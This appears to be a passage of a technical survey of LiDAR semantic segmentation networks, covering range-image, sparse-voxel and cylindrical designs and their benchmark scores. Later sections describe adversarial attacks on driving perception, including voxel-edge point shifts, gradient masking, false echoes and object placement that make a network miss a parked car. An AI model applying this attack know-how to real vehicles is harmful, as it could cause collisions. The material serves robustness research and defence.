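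Early comparisons with image networks were weak. Liu and colleagues tested only point cloud networks, and there is no obvious way to equate a change in a pixel's brightness with a movement of a point. Xiang and colleagues made a direct comparison on handwritten digits altered with FGSM. At ε = 0.3, an image network called LeNet classified 18.7% of them correctly, while a PointNet given points sampled from the same digits classified 96.8% correctly. But they had computed the changes on LeNet, so for PointNet this was only a transfer attack. Turning every pixel fully black or white raised LeNet's accuracy to 86.2%, so most of the gain did not require PointNet.

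Transfer between point cloud networks was also poor. Point shifts computed on one PointNet fooled PointNet++ 3.9% of the time and a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, 5.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues suspected that some special property of 3D networks limited transfer. A simpler explanation is that their attack minimizes the change needed to fool one network, so the altered point cloud lies just past that network's decision boundary and may not cross another's. Their more conspicuous clusters fooled the second PointNet 48.3% of the time, which fits this explanation, although they still fooled PointNet++ only 8.9% of the time.

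### From single objects to street scans

All of these experiments used single objects with one label each. Most of the objects were clean CAD models with points spread evenly over every side, unlike objects in a LiDAR scan. ScanObjectNN is more realistic, but it also consists of separate indoor objects.

The percentages don't carry over either. In a street scan with 120,000 points, 4% is 4,800 points, but for a person who returns 15 points at 50 m, it is less than one point. For a car 4.5 m long, the average shift in Xiang and colleagues' attack would be about 2 cm, less than the ranging noise of the HDL-64E. Someone who altered the stored data could hide such a shift in the noise, but the same noise might mask a physical shift.

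Segmentation also changes the attacker's task. A classifier makes one decision about the whole object, so a single new maximum in the global feature may be enough to change it. To make a car disappear from a segmented scan, an attacker has to change the labels of most of the car's points. Xiang and colleagues expected their method to extend to segmentation, and Liu and colleagues left that test to future work. By 2020 these papers had shown that small, deliberate changes could defeat point cloud classifiers, but had not measured how much of a street scan an attacker could relabel.

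## Networks that flatten the scan into an image, 2018 to 2025

Networks that process raw points spend much of their running time choosing points and searching for neighbours. A spinning LiDAR makes most of this work unnecessary because it measures in a regular order. Its lasers are stacked vertically, and the head turns by a small angle between firings, so arranging the points by direction gives a grid called the range image. In this grid, a point's neighbours are the pixels around it, and an ordinary image network can label the scan. The approach is fast, but each pixel holds only one point, and adjacent pixels can show surfaces metres apart.

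### The spherical projection

The projection starts from a point's range r = √(x² + y² + z²), its elevation θ = arcsin(z/r) and its azimuth φ, the angle of (x, y) around the sensor. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, the column u and row v are

u = ½ (1 − φ/π) · W,

v = (1 − (θ + f_down) / f) · H.

f is the sensor's vertical field of view, and f_down is the part of it below the horizontal, written as a positive angle. Rounding down gives whole-number pixel coordinates, counted from zero at the top left.

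As an example, the point (10, 5, −1), in metres, is projected onto an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels with a field of view from +3 to −25 degrees, so f = 28° and f_down = 25°. The range is √126 = 11.2 m, the azimuth is 26.6° (0.464 radians) and the elevation is −5.1°. Then u = ½ (1 − 0.464/π) · 1,024 = 436.4 and v = (1 − 19.9/28) · 64 = 18.5, so the point belongs in column 436, row 18. At this distance a pixel covers about 7 by 9 cm. The formula in the RangeNet++ paper uses the upper limit of the field of view instead of f_down. Taken literally, it would put this point in row 68, outside the image, whose last row is 63.

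The formula also assumes evenly spaced lasers. Near the horizon, the lasers of the HDL-64E are about a third of a degree apart, so about four share every three rows, while some rows lower down stay empty. *LiDAR-based Recurrent 3D Semantic Segmentation with Temporal Memory Alignment* (2021) describes many such collisions for the sensor used for another dataset, PandaSet, and gives each laser its own row instead. *KPRNet* (2020) arranges the points in the order the sensor captured them, which makes the image smoother.

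### SqueezeSeg and RangeNet++

Wu, Wan and colleagues (2017) started this line of work with *SqueezeSeg*, before SemanticKITTI existed. They took their labels from the bounding boxes in KITTI, counting every point inside a car's box as "car", and labeled only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Because the boxes covered only the 90 degrees in front of the vehicle, they used just that part of each scan and turned it into an image of 64 by 512 pixels. Their network, adapted from a small image classifier called SqueezeNet, processed a scan in 8.7 milliseconds.

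Its labels tended to blur at the edges of objects, so Wu and colleagues added a conditional random field, a step that adjusts the labels c to reduce

E(c) = Σ_i −log P(c_i) + Σ_{i,j} b_ij(c_i, c_j).

The first term keeps each label close to the network's own probabilities P. The second adds a penalty b_ij whenever two nearby, similar points have different labels. When Milioto and colleagues ran SqueezeSeg on full scans from SemanticKITTI, this step raised mIoU only from 29.5% to 30.8% and lowered the IoU for poles from 17.5% to 11.2%.

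RangeNet++ segments the full 360-degree scan into all 19 classes. Milioto and colleagues first correct the points for the car's movement during the sweep, which leaves some pixels with several points and others with none. They write the points into the image from farthest to nearest, so each pixel keeps only its nearest point. Each pixel stores five channels: range, x, y, z and intensity.

An encoder based on Darknet53, an image network, then reduces the width from 2,048 columns to 64, so that each column summarises a wider part of the scene. It keeps all 64 rows because there are so few. A decoder restores the full width, adding stored features from the encoder to recover edges, and a last layer gives every pixel one logit per class. The program has stored the row and column of every point, including the overwritten ones, and uses these to copy each pixel's label to all of its points.

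The final step corrects labels by a vote among nearest neighbours. For each point, the program takes a small window of pixels around it and compares their ranges with the point's own, counting pixels far from the centre as more distant. The k closest pixels vote on the point's label, except those beyond a cut-off of 1 m. Comparing ranges is faster than computing distances in 3D and gave almost the same accuracy.

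Suppose a point on a building 18 m away shares a pixel with a point on a car 10 m away. The pixel stores the car point, so the building point first receives the label "car". If the window also includes several building pixels, and k = 5, four of them vote "building". The fifth vote is "car", because the algorithm counts the point itself as its closest neighbour, with the label it has just received. The majority vote corrects the label to "building". If the window contains only car pixels, the label stays wrong.

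This correction raised the mIoU from 49.9% to 52.2%. The score for road did not change, but the score for cars rose from 86.4% to 91.4% and for poles from 38.9% to 47.9%, which is consistent with most of the corrected errors lying at edges. The full version processed 12 scans per second on a workstation graphics card. On an early Jetson AGX computer, only a version with 512 columns kept up with a sensor turning ten times a second, and its mIoU was 41.9%.

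### Shared pixels and object edges

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Rethinking Range View Representation for LiDAR Segmentation* that an image of 64 by 512 pixels has 32,768 places for about 120,000 points, so more than 70% of the points never reach the network. Widening the image to 2,048 columns gives more pixels than points, but some points still land on the same pixel while other pixels stay empty. Kong and colleagues found the best balance on SemanticKITTI at 1,920 columns. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) reported in *FRNet* that nearly 60% of the pixels are empty on nuScenes.

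Points in one pixel lie in almost the same direction but can be at different distances. Their distances differ mostly at the edge of an object, where one beam hits a car and the next passes it and hits a building 8 m behind. Copying the pixel's label to all its points then mislabels a strip of the building as "car", like a shadow. Milioto and colleagues named a second cause, the blurred output of the image network. If the label "car" extends one pixel too far in the image, points on the building are also mislabeled.

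In *FIDNet*, Zhao, Bai and Huang (2021) argued that shadows in the labelled scan come much more from points sharing a pixel than from blurry network output. When they displayed only the points that had reached their network, the boundaries were sharp even around thin poles. The shadows appeared once they added the points that had been overwritten by others in the same pixel. Their evidence is a few example scans from their own network, so the argument may not hold for networks with blurrier output.

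Xu and colleagues compared four networks' scores on pixels with their scores on points after the nearest-neighbour vote, and found a severe drop for every value of k they tried. Kong and colleagues found that, in images with 512 columns, the vote raised FIDNet's mIoU from 50.3% to 53.9% and that of CENet, a later network, from 55.4% to 59.9%. Part of the difficulty is that no single cut-off suits a whole scan. *FLARES* (2025) makes the cut-off depend on range, because distant points are so sparse that few neighbours fall within it, while outliers do more damage close to the sensor. *RangeSAM* (2025), which adapts the large image model Segment Anything 2 to range images, still corrects its labels by nearest neighbours.

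### SalsaNext, FIDNet, CENet and LENet

Cortinhal, Tzelepis and Aksoy (2020) reached 59.5% on SemanticKITTI with *SalsaNext*, which has 6.7 million weights, compared with 50 million in RangeNet++. They added their changes one by one to an older network that scored 44.8%. Extra layers at the start, which take in a wider area, added 1.2 points, and dilated convolutions, which skip pixels to cover more of the image with the same number of weights, added 0.5. Shrinking the image by averaging pixels instead of using learned weights added 3.6, and enlarging it with pixel-shuffle, which rearranges channels into pixels, added 2.6.

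The largest gain, 6.5 points, came from adding the Lovász-Softmax loss, a smooth substitute for IoU that let Cortinhal and colleagues train the network on something close to the final score. They also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction and found that uncertainty due to noisy measurements was highest at the edges of segments and on distant objects.

Zhao and colleagues based FIDNet on the observation that a single pixel of a range image is a measured position in space, whereas a pixel of a photograph means little by itself. The network's first two layers therefore process each pixel separately, as PointNet does with points, before a standard image network combines neighbouring pixels. The decoder has no weights. It enlarges the smaller feature maps by interpolation, much as PointNet++ interpolates between centres, and stacks them.

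FIDNet also replaces the vote with a simpler rule, nearest label assignment. Each overwritten point takes the label of whichever pixel in a 5-by-5 window has the range closest to its own. In the example above, the building point takes its label from a building pixel, and the mistaken "car" label no longer counts. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, this rule beat the vote by 0.8 points for FIDNet and 0.7 for CENet.

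According to Kong and colleagues, CENet (2022) keeps FIDNet's interpolation and a similar encoder, and adds losses at intermediate stages during training. Its gain over FIDNet was largest on narrow images, where it scored 60.7% with 512 columns compared with FIDNet's 51.3%. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) tested it as one of two range-image networks because of its speed and accuracy. LENet (2023) uses convolutions of several sizes to weight the features in its encoder, and follows each interpolation in the decoder with a single convolution.

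### PolarNet and the view from above

A map seen from above separates a car from the building behind it because they stand in different places on the ground. But in a square grid, cells near the sensor contain many points and most distant cells contain none. *PolarNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead divided the ground by azimuth and horizontal distance, so that cells become wider farther out. Both grids averaged 0.7 points per cell, but the standard deviation fell from 3.2 in the square grid to 1.4 in the polar one.

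Fewer cells mix different classes in the polar grid than in the square grid. On average, 99.3% of the points in a polar cell share a label, compared with 98.75% in a square cell. If every point took the most common label in its cell, the mIoU would be 98.5% for the polar grid and 97.3% for the square grid. Both limits are far above the networks' actual scores, so mixed cells can account for only a small part of the errors.

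PolarNet applies a small PointNet to the points in each cell and keeps the maximum of each channel. A 2D network then combines the cells. The left and right edges of the grid meet in real space, so Zhang and colleagues use a ring convolution that wraps from one to the other. An ordinary convolution on a range image stops at the edge and splits any object directly behind the vehicle in two. PolarNet outputs logits at several heights for each cell, so a branch and the car below it can have different labels. It beat the best earlier result on SemanticKITTI by 2.1 points with a third as many weights.

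The maximum also brings back PointNet's weakness to added points within each cell, and the convolutions can carry the effect to neighbouring cells.

### FRNet

Xu and colleagues returned to the range image but stopped discarding points. Each pixel corresponds to a frustum, a narrow pyramid of space that widens away from the sensor. For every point p in a frustum, FRNet computes

f_p = MLP(p ⊕ (p − p̄)),

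where p̄ is the average of the points in that frustum. If one frustum contains a car point at 10 m and a building point at 18 m, their average lies at 14 m and the two points differ from it by about 4 m in opposite directions, so they have different features from the start. The maximum over the frustum gives the features of the pixel.

A 2D network based on CENet processes the image in stages. After each stage, FRNet copies each pixel's features back to its points, combines them with the points' own features, and pools the result into the image again. The last layer computes logits for points rather than pixels, so the car and building points can receive different labels and no vote is necessary.

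The table gives SemanticKITTI test scores by image width, as reported by Kong and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues measured the speeds, in scans per second, on one graphics card.

| | 512 columns | 1,024 columns | 2,048 columns | Weights (millions) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RangeNet++ | 41.9% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 50.4 | 12 |
| SalsaNext | – | – | 59.5% | 6.7 | – |
| FIDNet | 51.3% | 56.0% | 59.5% | 6.1 | 32 |
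| CENet | 60.7% | 62.3% | 64.7% | 6.8 | 33 |
| FRNet | 73.3% | – | – | 10.0 | 29 |

Xu and colleagues also trained FRNet on mixtures of two scans and filled in empty pixels, so its lead does not come from its architecture alone. The speeds also need some caution, because creating the range image can take up to 83% of the total running time, according to Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *HARP-NeXt*, presents a later network built to reduce that delay.

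In their 2026 comparison, Abou Haidar and colleagues retrained ten networks under the same conditions. FRNet had the highest mIoU on SemanticKITTI's 19 classes, at 66.0%. But when they merged pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists into one class, FRNet's IoU for that class was only 55.6%, compared with 83.5% for a network that works on small 3D cells. They attribute this to the projection, which handles small, sparse objects poorly. Convolutions that mix a person with the background seem a more likely reason than overwritten points, which FRNet rules out by keeping every point.

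### What the image exposes

Four of the five channels in a pixel depend on a single measurement. The beam's direction is fixed, so the range determines x, y and z. If the example point moves 1 m farther along its beam, it becomes (10.9, 5.4, −1.1) but stays in column 436, row 18, and no other pixel changes. A sideways shift of 7 cm can move it into the next column, leaving a hole behind and perhaps overwriting another point. An attack that changes the five channels independently, as if they were colours, can produce pixels that no scan could contain. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for range images, which generates whole images that mislead RangeNet++ and CENet.

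When the nearest point fills each pixel, a point added in front of a surface replaces that surface in the network's input, while one added behind it in the same pixel leaves the input unchanged. In FRNet, both would shift the average of the frustum and could change its maximum, because FRNet also uses the points that would otherwise be overwritten. An attacker could therefore influence its result even with points hidden behind a surface.

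Neighbouring pixels in the image can represent points at very different depths. Zhao and colleagues liken a 3-by-3 convolution to PointNet++'s search for neighbours, except that the convolution selects them by angle instead of by distance in metres. If a person is 10 m from the sensor and the wall behind them is 30 m away, the convolution combines points 20 m apart, which PointNet++ would not group at its finer levels. The range channel records the gap, so the network can learn to discount the wall, but its structure does not ensure this. Altered points on the wall could therefore change the labels on the person.

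Finally, the image's rows match the lasers of one sensor model. Each row covers 0.44 degrees in a SemanticKITTI image and 1.25 degrees in a nuScenes image. A person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide at 10 m covers about 22 rows and 16 columns in a SemanticKITTI image 2,048 pixels wide. In a nuScenes image with 1,920 columns, the same person is almost as wide but only seven or eight rows high. A network trained only on SemanticKITTI images has no examples of people with these proportions. Xu and colleagues report that FIDNet's mIoU fell from 58.8% to 29.9% in a simulated change of sensor.

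## Networks that divide space into sparse cells, 2019 to 2021

In a range image, neighbouring pixels can lie metres apart in space. A grid of small 3D cells, called voxels, avoids this because neighbouring cells are always close together. To put a point into a cell, a program divides its coordinates by the side length v of a cell and rounds down:

(i, j, k) = (⌊x/v⌋, ⌊y/v⌋, ⌊z/v⌋).

With 5 cm cells, the point (10, 5, −1) lands in cell (200, 100, −20). A 3D convolution can then combine each cell with the 26 around it.

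Storing every cell in a scene takes a lot of memory. A street scene 100 m long, 100 m wide and 10 m high contains 800 million cells measuring 5 cm on each side. A scan of 120,000 points can occupy at most 120,000 of them, or 0.015%. If a network stored 32 four-byte numbers for every cell, a single layer would need about 100 gigabytes, nearly all of it for empty cells.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Searching Efficient 3D Architectures with Sparse Point-Voxel Convolution*, showed how memory and running time limit dense networks. A graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory could run an earlier dense network, PVCNN, on a grid of at most 128 cells per side. On a street scene, that makes each cell almost 80 cm wide, and PVCNN scored 39.0% mIoU on SemanticKITTI. Cutting the scene into 244 pieces allowed 5 cm cells but took 35 seconds per scan. A similar network that stored only the occupied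 cells used 5 cm cells for the whole scene, scored 58.8% and took 0.085 seconds.

### Sparse convolution

Skipping the empty cells in the input isn't enough, because an ordinary convolution fills them. One occupied cell affects the 27 cells in a 3×3×3 block around it, and after a second layer it affects 125. Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten (2017), in *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks*, therefore computed outputs only at cells that already contained something. Choy, Gwak and Savarese (2019), in *4D Spatio-Temporal ConvNets*, wrote the operation in a more general form:

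x_u^out = Σ_{i ∈ N(u)} W_i x_{u+i}^in, for u ∈ C_out.

Here u is the position of a cell, i is an offset to a nearby cell, and W_i is the weight matrix for that offset. N(u) contains only the offsets that lead to occupied cells, and C_out lists the cells that receive an output. In Graham and colleagues' version, C_out is the list of occupied input cells.

In a simple example, five occupied cells have one feature each. A, B and C lie in a row on the road, D is directly above C, as at the edge of a kerb, and E is farther along the road. The weight is 1 for the cell itself, 0.5 for the next cell on either side along the row, −1 for the cell above, 1 for the cell below and 0 for the other 22 offsets.

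| Cell | Position | Input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 | 4 |
| C | (2, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 | 3 |
| D | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 × 3 | 4 |
| E | (6, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary convolution would also give the empty cell at (3, 0, 0) an output of 1.5, from its neighbour C, but the sparse version leaves that cell empty.

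To find the neighbours, the program stores the positions of the occupied cells in a hash table, a structure that takes about as long to search with a hundred thousand entries as with five. It looks up all 27 offsets for each cell and lists the pairs of input and output cells it finds, 13 in this example. It then multiplies all the inputs that share an offset by the same weight matrix in one operation, which suits graphics cards. The occupied cells stay the same from layer to layer, so the program can reuse the list until the network changes the cell size.

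E is too far away to exchange information with the other four, no matter how many of these layers follow. Graham and colleagues solved this with strided convolutions, which merge cells into larger ones. Doubling the cell size puts A and B in one cell, C and D in the next, and E two cells beyond that. Doubling it again puts A to D in one cell and E in the cell next to it.

### MinkowskiNet

Choy and colleagues built deep networks, some with more than 40 layers, almost entirely from sparse convolutions. They named them after Minkowski space, the four-dimensional space-time of physics, because the same operation can treat time as a fourth dimension. The segmentation version, often called MinkUNet, is U-shaped. On the way down, strided convolutions double the side length of the cells four times, from 5 cm to 80 cm in the version that Tang and colleagues tested on street scans. On the way up,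 the network returns to the small cells in steps, combining its features at each size with those stored on the way down. The last layer computes logits for each occupied 5 cm cell, and every point takes the label of the nearest cell.

Two points in the same cell always receive the same label. During training, Choy and colleagues ignored cells whose points belonged to different classes.

On ScanNet, a collection of scanned rooms, MinkowskiNet scored 67.9% mIoU, compared with 48.4% for the best earlier published method. It later reached 73.4% with cells of 2 cm instead of 5 cm. Choy and colleagues also tested it on simulated street scenes with added noise, where processing several time steps together raised mIoU from 76.7% to 79.8% but lowered IoU for pedestrians from 66.7% to 61.6%. Later studies of LiDAR segmentation mostly use the three-dimensional version, which reads one scan at a time.

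### SPVCNN

A person half a metre wide and 1.7 m tall fits into two or three of MinkowskiNet's largest cells, which may also contain part of a bicycle or a wall. Tang and colleagues argued that cells this large lose small objects, so they added a second branch that never groups points. Their network, SPVCNN, has the same U shape as MinkowskiNet, with the point branch running beside it.

At the start of each block, the network averages the features of the points in each cell and applies sparse convolutions to the cells. It then returns the result to the points by trilinear interpolation, which mixes the features of the eight nearest cells according to distance. A point a quarter of the way from one cell centre to the next along all three axes takes 42% of its features (0.75³) from the nearest cell. A small network like PointNet's h also processes each point's features separately. The block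 adds the two results, so points in the same cell can have different labels. The small network increases the number of multiplications by only about 4%.

Adding the point branch raised the score on the SemanticKITTI test set from 63.1% (MinkowskiNet) to 63.8% (SPVCNN) when both networks had about 22 million weights, and by 1.6 points when both had 8.8 million. Tang and colleagues also ran an automatic search over the number of layers and channels, and the best network it found, SPVNAS, scored 66.4% with 12.5 million weights. Compared with MinkowskiNet, SPVNAS raised IoU from 60.9% to 65.7% for people and from 18.7% to 43.7% for motorcyclists, but these gains combine the effects of the point branch and the search.

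Tang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the point branch responds to small objects. They marked the 10% of points with the strongest features in each branch, and those marked in the point branch included more than 80% of the points on bicyclists, a far larger share than in the voxel branch.

### Cylinder3D

Equal cubes suit rooms, where points are spread fairly evenly, better than streets. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Cylindrical and Asymmetrical 3D Convolution Networks for LiDAR Segmentation*, divided space by horizontal distance, azimuth and height instead. PolarNet had used a similar grid on the ground but processed it with a 2D network, whereas Cylinder3D applies 3D convolutions. Its grid has 480 steps of distance, 360 of azimuth and 32 of height, so each cell is one degree wide. The width in metres is the distance times π/180:

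at 5 m: 5 × 0.01745 = 0.087 m,

at 50 m: 50 × 0.01745 = 0.87 m.

The HDL-64E fires about six times per degree, so each laser can put about six points side by side in a cylindrical cell one degree wide, whether the cell is near or far. At 50 m, neighbouring points are 15 cm apart, which is wider than a 5 cm cubic cell. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of cells that contained points in SemanticKITTI. Within 10 m of the sensor, it was about 20% for both cylindrical and cubic cells. Between 40 and 50 m, it was 1.3% for cylindrical cells and 0.2% for cubic ones. Most cylindrical cells are still empty, so the network also uses sparse convolution.

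Cylinder3D's cells lose detail at a distance. A person at 50 m is narrower than one cell and can share it with adjacent objects. The network therefore ends with a refinement step that combines each point's features from before and after the 3D network and labels each point separately.

Cylinder3D also changes the shape of the kernels. An ordinary block applies two 3×3×3 kernels in a row. Cylinder3D instead uses two flat kernels, a 3×1×3 kernel for distance and height and a 1×3×3 kernel for azimuth and height. One path applies them in this order, a parallel path applies them in reverse, and the block adds the results. The four flat kernels across both paths have 36 positions in total, compared with 54 for the two full ones, which saves memory and computation.

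On the validation sequence, switching from cubes to cylindrical cells raised mIoU from 58.1% to 61.0%, and the flat kernels raised it to 63.8%. A module that gathers context from the whole scene added 1.4 points and the refinement step 0.7, for a final score of 65.9%. Zhu and colleagues say the flat kernels suit the box-like shapes of cars and trucks, but this can't be the whole explanation, because people were among the classes that gained most, by about 10 points. The network with cubic cells was also a fairly weak baseline, since Tang and colleagues' MinkowskiNet had reached 61.1% on the same sequence.

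### Scores then and in 2026

The table compares test scores from 2019 to 2021 with those Abou Haidar and colleagues obtained in 2026, when they retrained three of the networks in the same way.

| | SemanticKITTI test, 2020–2021 | SemanticKITTI, retrained | nuScenes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 63.1% | 64.3% | 73.5% |
| SPVCNN | 63.8% | 65.3% | 72.6% |
| SPVNAS | 66.4% | – | – |
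| Cylinder3D | 67.8% | 63.2% | 76.1% |

Cylinder3D ranked first on SemanticKITTI when it appeared, but it came last of the three after retraining. Zhu and colleagues say the published test scores include extras such as averaging predictions over flipped and rotated copies of a scan, which may explain part of its original lead. On nuScenes, where the points are sparser, Cylinder3D is still clearly ahead of the other two. SPVCNN beats MinkowskiNet by one point on SemanticKITTI but loses by 0.9 on nuScenes, so its point branch doesn't seem to give a reliable advantage in mIoU.

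All three still serve as baselines in 2026. Abou Haidar and colleagues also use MinkowskiNet as the reference for robustness, dividing every other network's error on corrupted scans by MinkowskiNet's. MinkowskiNet is still competitive on clean scans. The best of their ten networks beat it by only 1.7 points on SemanticKITTI, and when they merged the classes into seven broad groups, it came within 0.1 points of first place. Speed is a bigger weakness, since SPVCNN processed four SemanticKITTI scans per second on the Jetson AGX Orin, while the sensor produces ten.

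Newer networks have kept the basic design. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) called voxel networks the most popular approach to the task. *NUC-Net* (2025) modifies Cylinder3D's 3D network and adds a point branch. *LVCA-Net* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses cylindrical cells and sparse convolutions, and reached 67.2% on SemanticKITTI and 77.1% on nuScenes. Gong and colleagues describe the same compromise as before, in which large cells mix different objects and small ones quickly use up memory.

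### Small shifts and cell edges

Because coordinates are rounded to cells, a point can stay in the same cell after one shift, while a much smaller shift moves another point into a new cell. With 5 cm cells, a point at x = 12.310 m is in cell 246, which runs from 12.30 to 12.35 m, since 12.310 / 0.05 = 246.2 and the result is rounded down. If an attacker moves the point by 3 cm to 12.340 m, the result is 246.8 and the point stays in cell 246. A second point at 12.349 m is also in cell 246, but a shift of only 2 mm moves it to 12.351 m, which is in cell 247.

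A network that used only the occupied cells and the intensities of their points would receive the same input after the 3 cm shift. In practice, networks often also receive some information about a point's position inside its cell. For example, when a cell contains three points and the network averages their coordinates, moving one point by 3 cm shifts the average by 1 cm. SPVCNN's point branch can also use the exact coordinates.

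The 2 mm shift can have a much larger effect. Suppose cell C in the earlier example contains a single point, which crosses into the empty cell at (3, 0, 0). C disappears from the list of occupied cells. B loses a neighbour and its output falls from 4 to 2.5, while D's falls from 4 to 1. The new cell has an output of 3. The network responds as if the point had moved a whole cell, 25 times as far as it did. If both cells had contained other points, the list would not have changed and the effect would have been smaller.

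If points are spread evenly within their cells, 8% of them lie within 2 mm of an edge along any one axis. Shifts of up to 2 mm along each axis can therefore move about 22% of points (1 − 0.92³) into another cell, which is more than 26,000 points in a scan of 120,000. Shifts of up to 2.5 cm can move every point into another cell. The HDL-64E's ranging noise is of a similar size, so ordinary scans are full of random crossings and a network learns to handle them in training. An attacker, however, can choose crossings that all push the labels in the same direction.

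Points can also cross the edges of cylindrical cells, but the distances are different. At 50 m, a point in the middle of a cell has to move 43 cm sideways to leave it. Along the beam, the steps are only about 10 cm if the 480 steps cover 50 m. According to *Point-to-Voxel Knowledge Distillation for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Cylinder3D also keeps the maximum of each channel over the points in a cell, so it shares PolarNet's weakness to added points. In SPVCNN's voxel branch, a point added to a full cell would only shift an average.

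Rounding also interrupts the gradient. A point's cell number is constant inside a cell and jumps at the edge, so its derivative is zero inside the cell and undefined at the edge. The attacker's gradient therefore includes the effects of features such as coordinates and intensity, but not the effect of moving a point into another cell. An attack like PGD may still push points across edges by accident, which may help or hurt the attack. This is a form of gradient masking, so a weak result from such an attack is poor evidence that a voxel network is robust. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when calculating the gradient, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did against image defences with similar steps, or can test changes using only the network's outputs. Rounding may offer little protection even against ordinary gradient attacks. When Mahima and colleagues added a step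 that rounds the coordinates and removes duplicates, it made little difference to the robustness of MinkowskiNet and SPVCNN.

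## Placed objects and false echoes, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who edits a stored scan can put a point anywhere, but an attacker on a street has to change what the sensor measures, by sending light into it or changing the surfaces around it. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, divides LiDAR attacks into laser projection, shape manipulation and object placement. Laser projection can add false echoes or suppress real ones, and the table lists these two uses separately, making four methods in total.

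| Method | Change in the scan | Main physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| False echoes injected by light | Points appear on an object that does not exist | Points can lie only along the sensor's own beams |
| Real echoes suppressed by light | Points on a real object vanish or scatter | The light must reach the sensor for as long as the effect lasts |
| Specially shaped objects | Points appear on an unusual surface | Every point lies where a beam meets that surface |
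| Ordinary objects in chosen places | Small extra groups of points appear | The sensor must have a clear view of the objects |

### What a beam allows

The sensor takes the direction of each point from its own hardware, so false light can change only the distance. If it changes the distance by δ, the point p moves to

p′ = p + δ · p / ‖p‖.

A false echo that arrives one nanosecond after the real one would have arrived puts the point 15 cm too far away.

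Because the sensor usually keeps one distance per beam, every false point replaces a real one. If a beam that would have measured a wall 20 m away records a false point at 6 m, the wall has a gap in the point cloud. An attacker can use light to remove an object in the same way, by making the sensor record a different distance. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) produces false echoes closer than the sensor's minimum distance. A later method scatters the points at random distances instead.

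A real object adds points only on the side facing the sensor, and it hides whatever is behind it. An object of width w at distance d casts a shadow of width wD/d at distance D, so a sign half a metre wide at 10 m hides a one-metre strip of a wall at 20 m. Because a parked van also blocks the sensor's view, no placed object can add points behind the van.

### Shaped objects and incomplete cars

Earlier attacks on point clouds moved each point freely. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019) instead changed the surface of an object and simulated where the beams would hit it. They looked for shapes that the detector in Baidu Apollo, a platform for self-driving cars, would either miss or give a wrong label chosen in advance. Apollo sorts points into cells and counts them, which interrupts the gradient just as rounding does in voxel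 networks. Cao and colleagues replaced the counts with a smooth approximation to follow the gradient from the detector's output back to the object's shape. They 3D-printed the objects and reported that these consistently misled the system on a moving car.

Other researchers used light to inject false points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that blindly injecting points had little success, but optimising their positions against Apollo's network worked about 75% of the time. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) examined why the attack could make Apollo detect a car just in front of the sensor from only 60 points, when a real car there returns about 2,000.

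Sun and colleagues traced this to occlusion. Real cars often return few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. Detectors have to recognise these cars, but they do not check whether anything is blocking the view. A car that returns 2,000 points at 6 m returns about 60 at 35 m. An unobstructed car at 6 m cannot physically return so few, because most of the beams would have to pass through it.

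Sun and colleagues gave the false points the shape of a partly hidden car, which required no access to the detector. In tests on about 15,000 scans from KITTI, this fooled three detectors around 80% of the time, although one used a view from above, one used voxels and one used raw points. By contrast, 20 patterns optimised against one of the detectors, Apollo, all failed on the other two. A check for impossible occlusion reduced the success rate of the car-shaped points to 5.5%. Segmentation networks may share the detectors' weakness because they also have to label distant and half-hidden cars from a few points, but these experiments covered only detectors.

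### Hiding a car from a segmentation network

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, carried out what they describe as the first physical attack on LiDAR segmentation with real-world tests. They aimed to hide a parked car by making the network label its points as ground, which could lead to a collision. They also aimed to make the network label the road ahead as vegetation, which could make a vehicle stop suddenly or swerve.

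Zhu and colleagues used ordinary objects such as cardboard and road signs, because specially shaped objects are hard to make precisely and look suspicious, and aiming light at a moving sensor is difficult. To find suitable locations, they represented each object as a small cluster of points and kept changing its shape at random, so that the effect would depend on where the object stood rather than its exact shape.

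The same objects had to work in many successive scans, because the scene changes as a vehicle approaches. This made good locations hard to find, and counting relabelled points was a poor guide to the search. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compared the features the network uses to summarise the whole scene with those of a reference scene, either a road without a parked car or a place full of vegetation. They favoured locations that made the two sets of features more alike, a technique they call "semantic misleading". This raised the success rate, while objects placed at random had little effect.

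In PointNet, a few added points can change a car's labels through the global feature. But Zhu and colleagues ran PointNet on blocks 15 m square, so an object could affect only the points in its own block.

They first tested the attack in a black-box setting on SemanticKITTI with simulated objects, using 20 scenes for each goal and five consecutive scans per scene. The table gives the share of targeted points that received the intended wrong label.

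| | Car labelled as ground | Road labelled as vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82% | 78% |
| SqueezeSeg | 77% | 66% |
| Cylinder3D | 72% | 63% |
| PointNet++ | 69% | 60% |
| PointASNL | 62% | 58% |

PointASNL, the most robust of the five, chooses its sample points adaptively and combines information from near and distant points. The Cylinder3D result matters more for later systems because Cylinder3D performed much better than PointNet on ordinary street scans.

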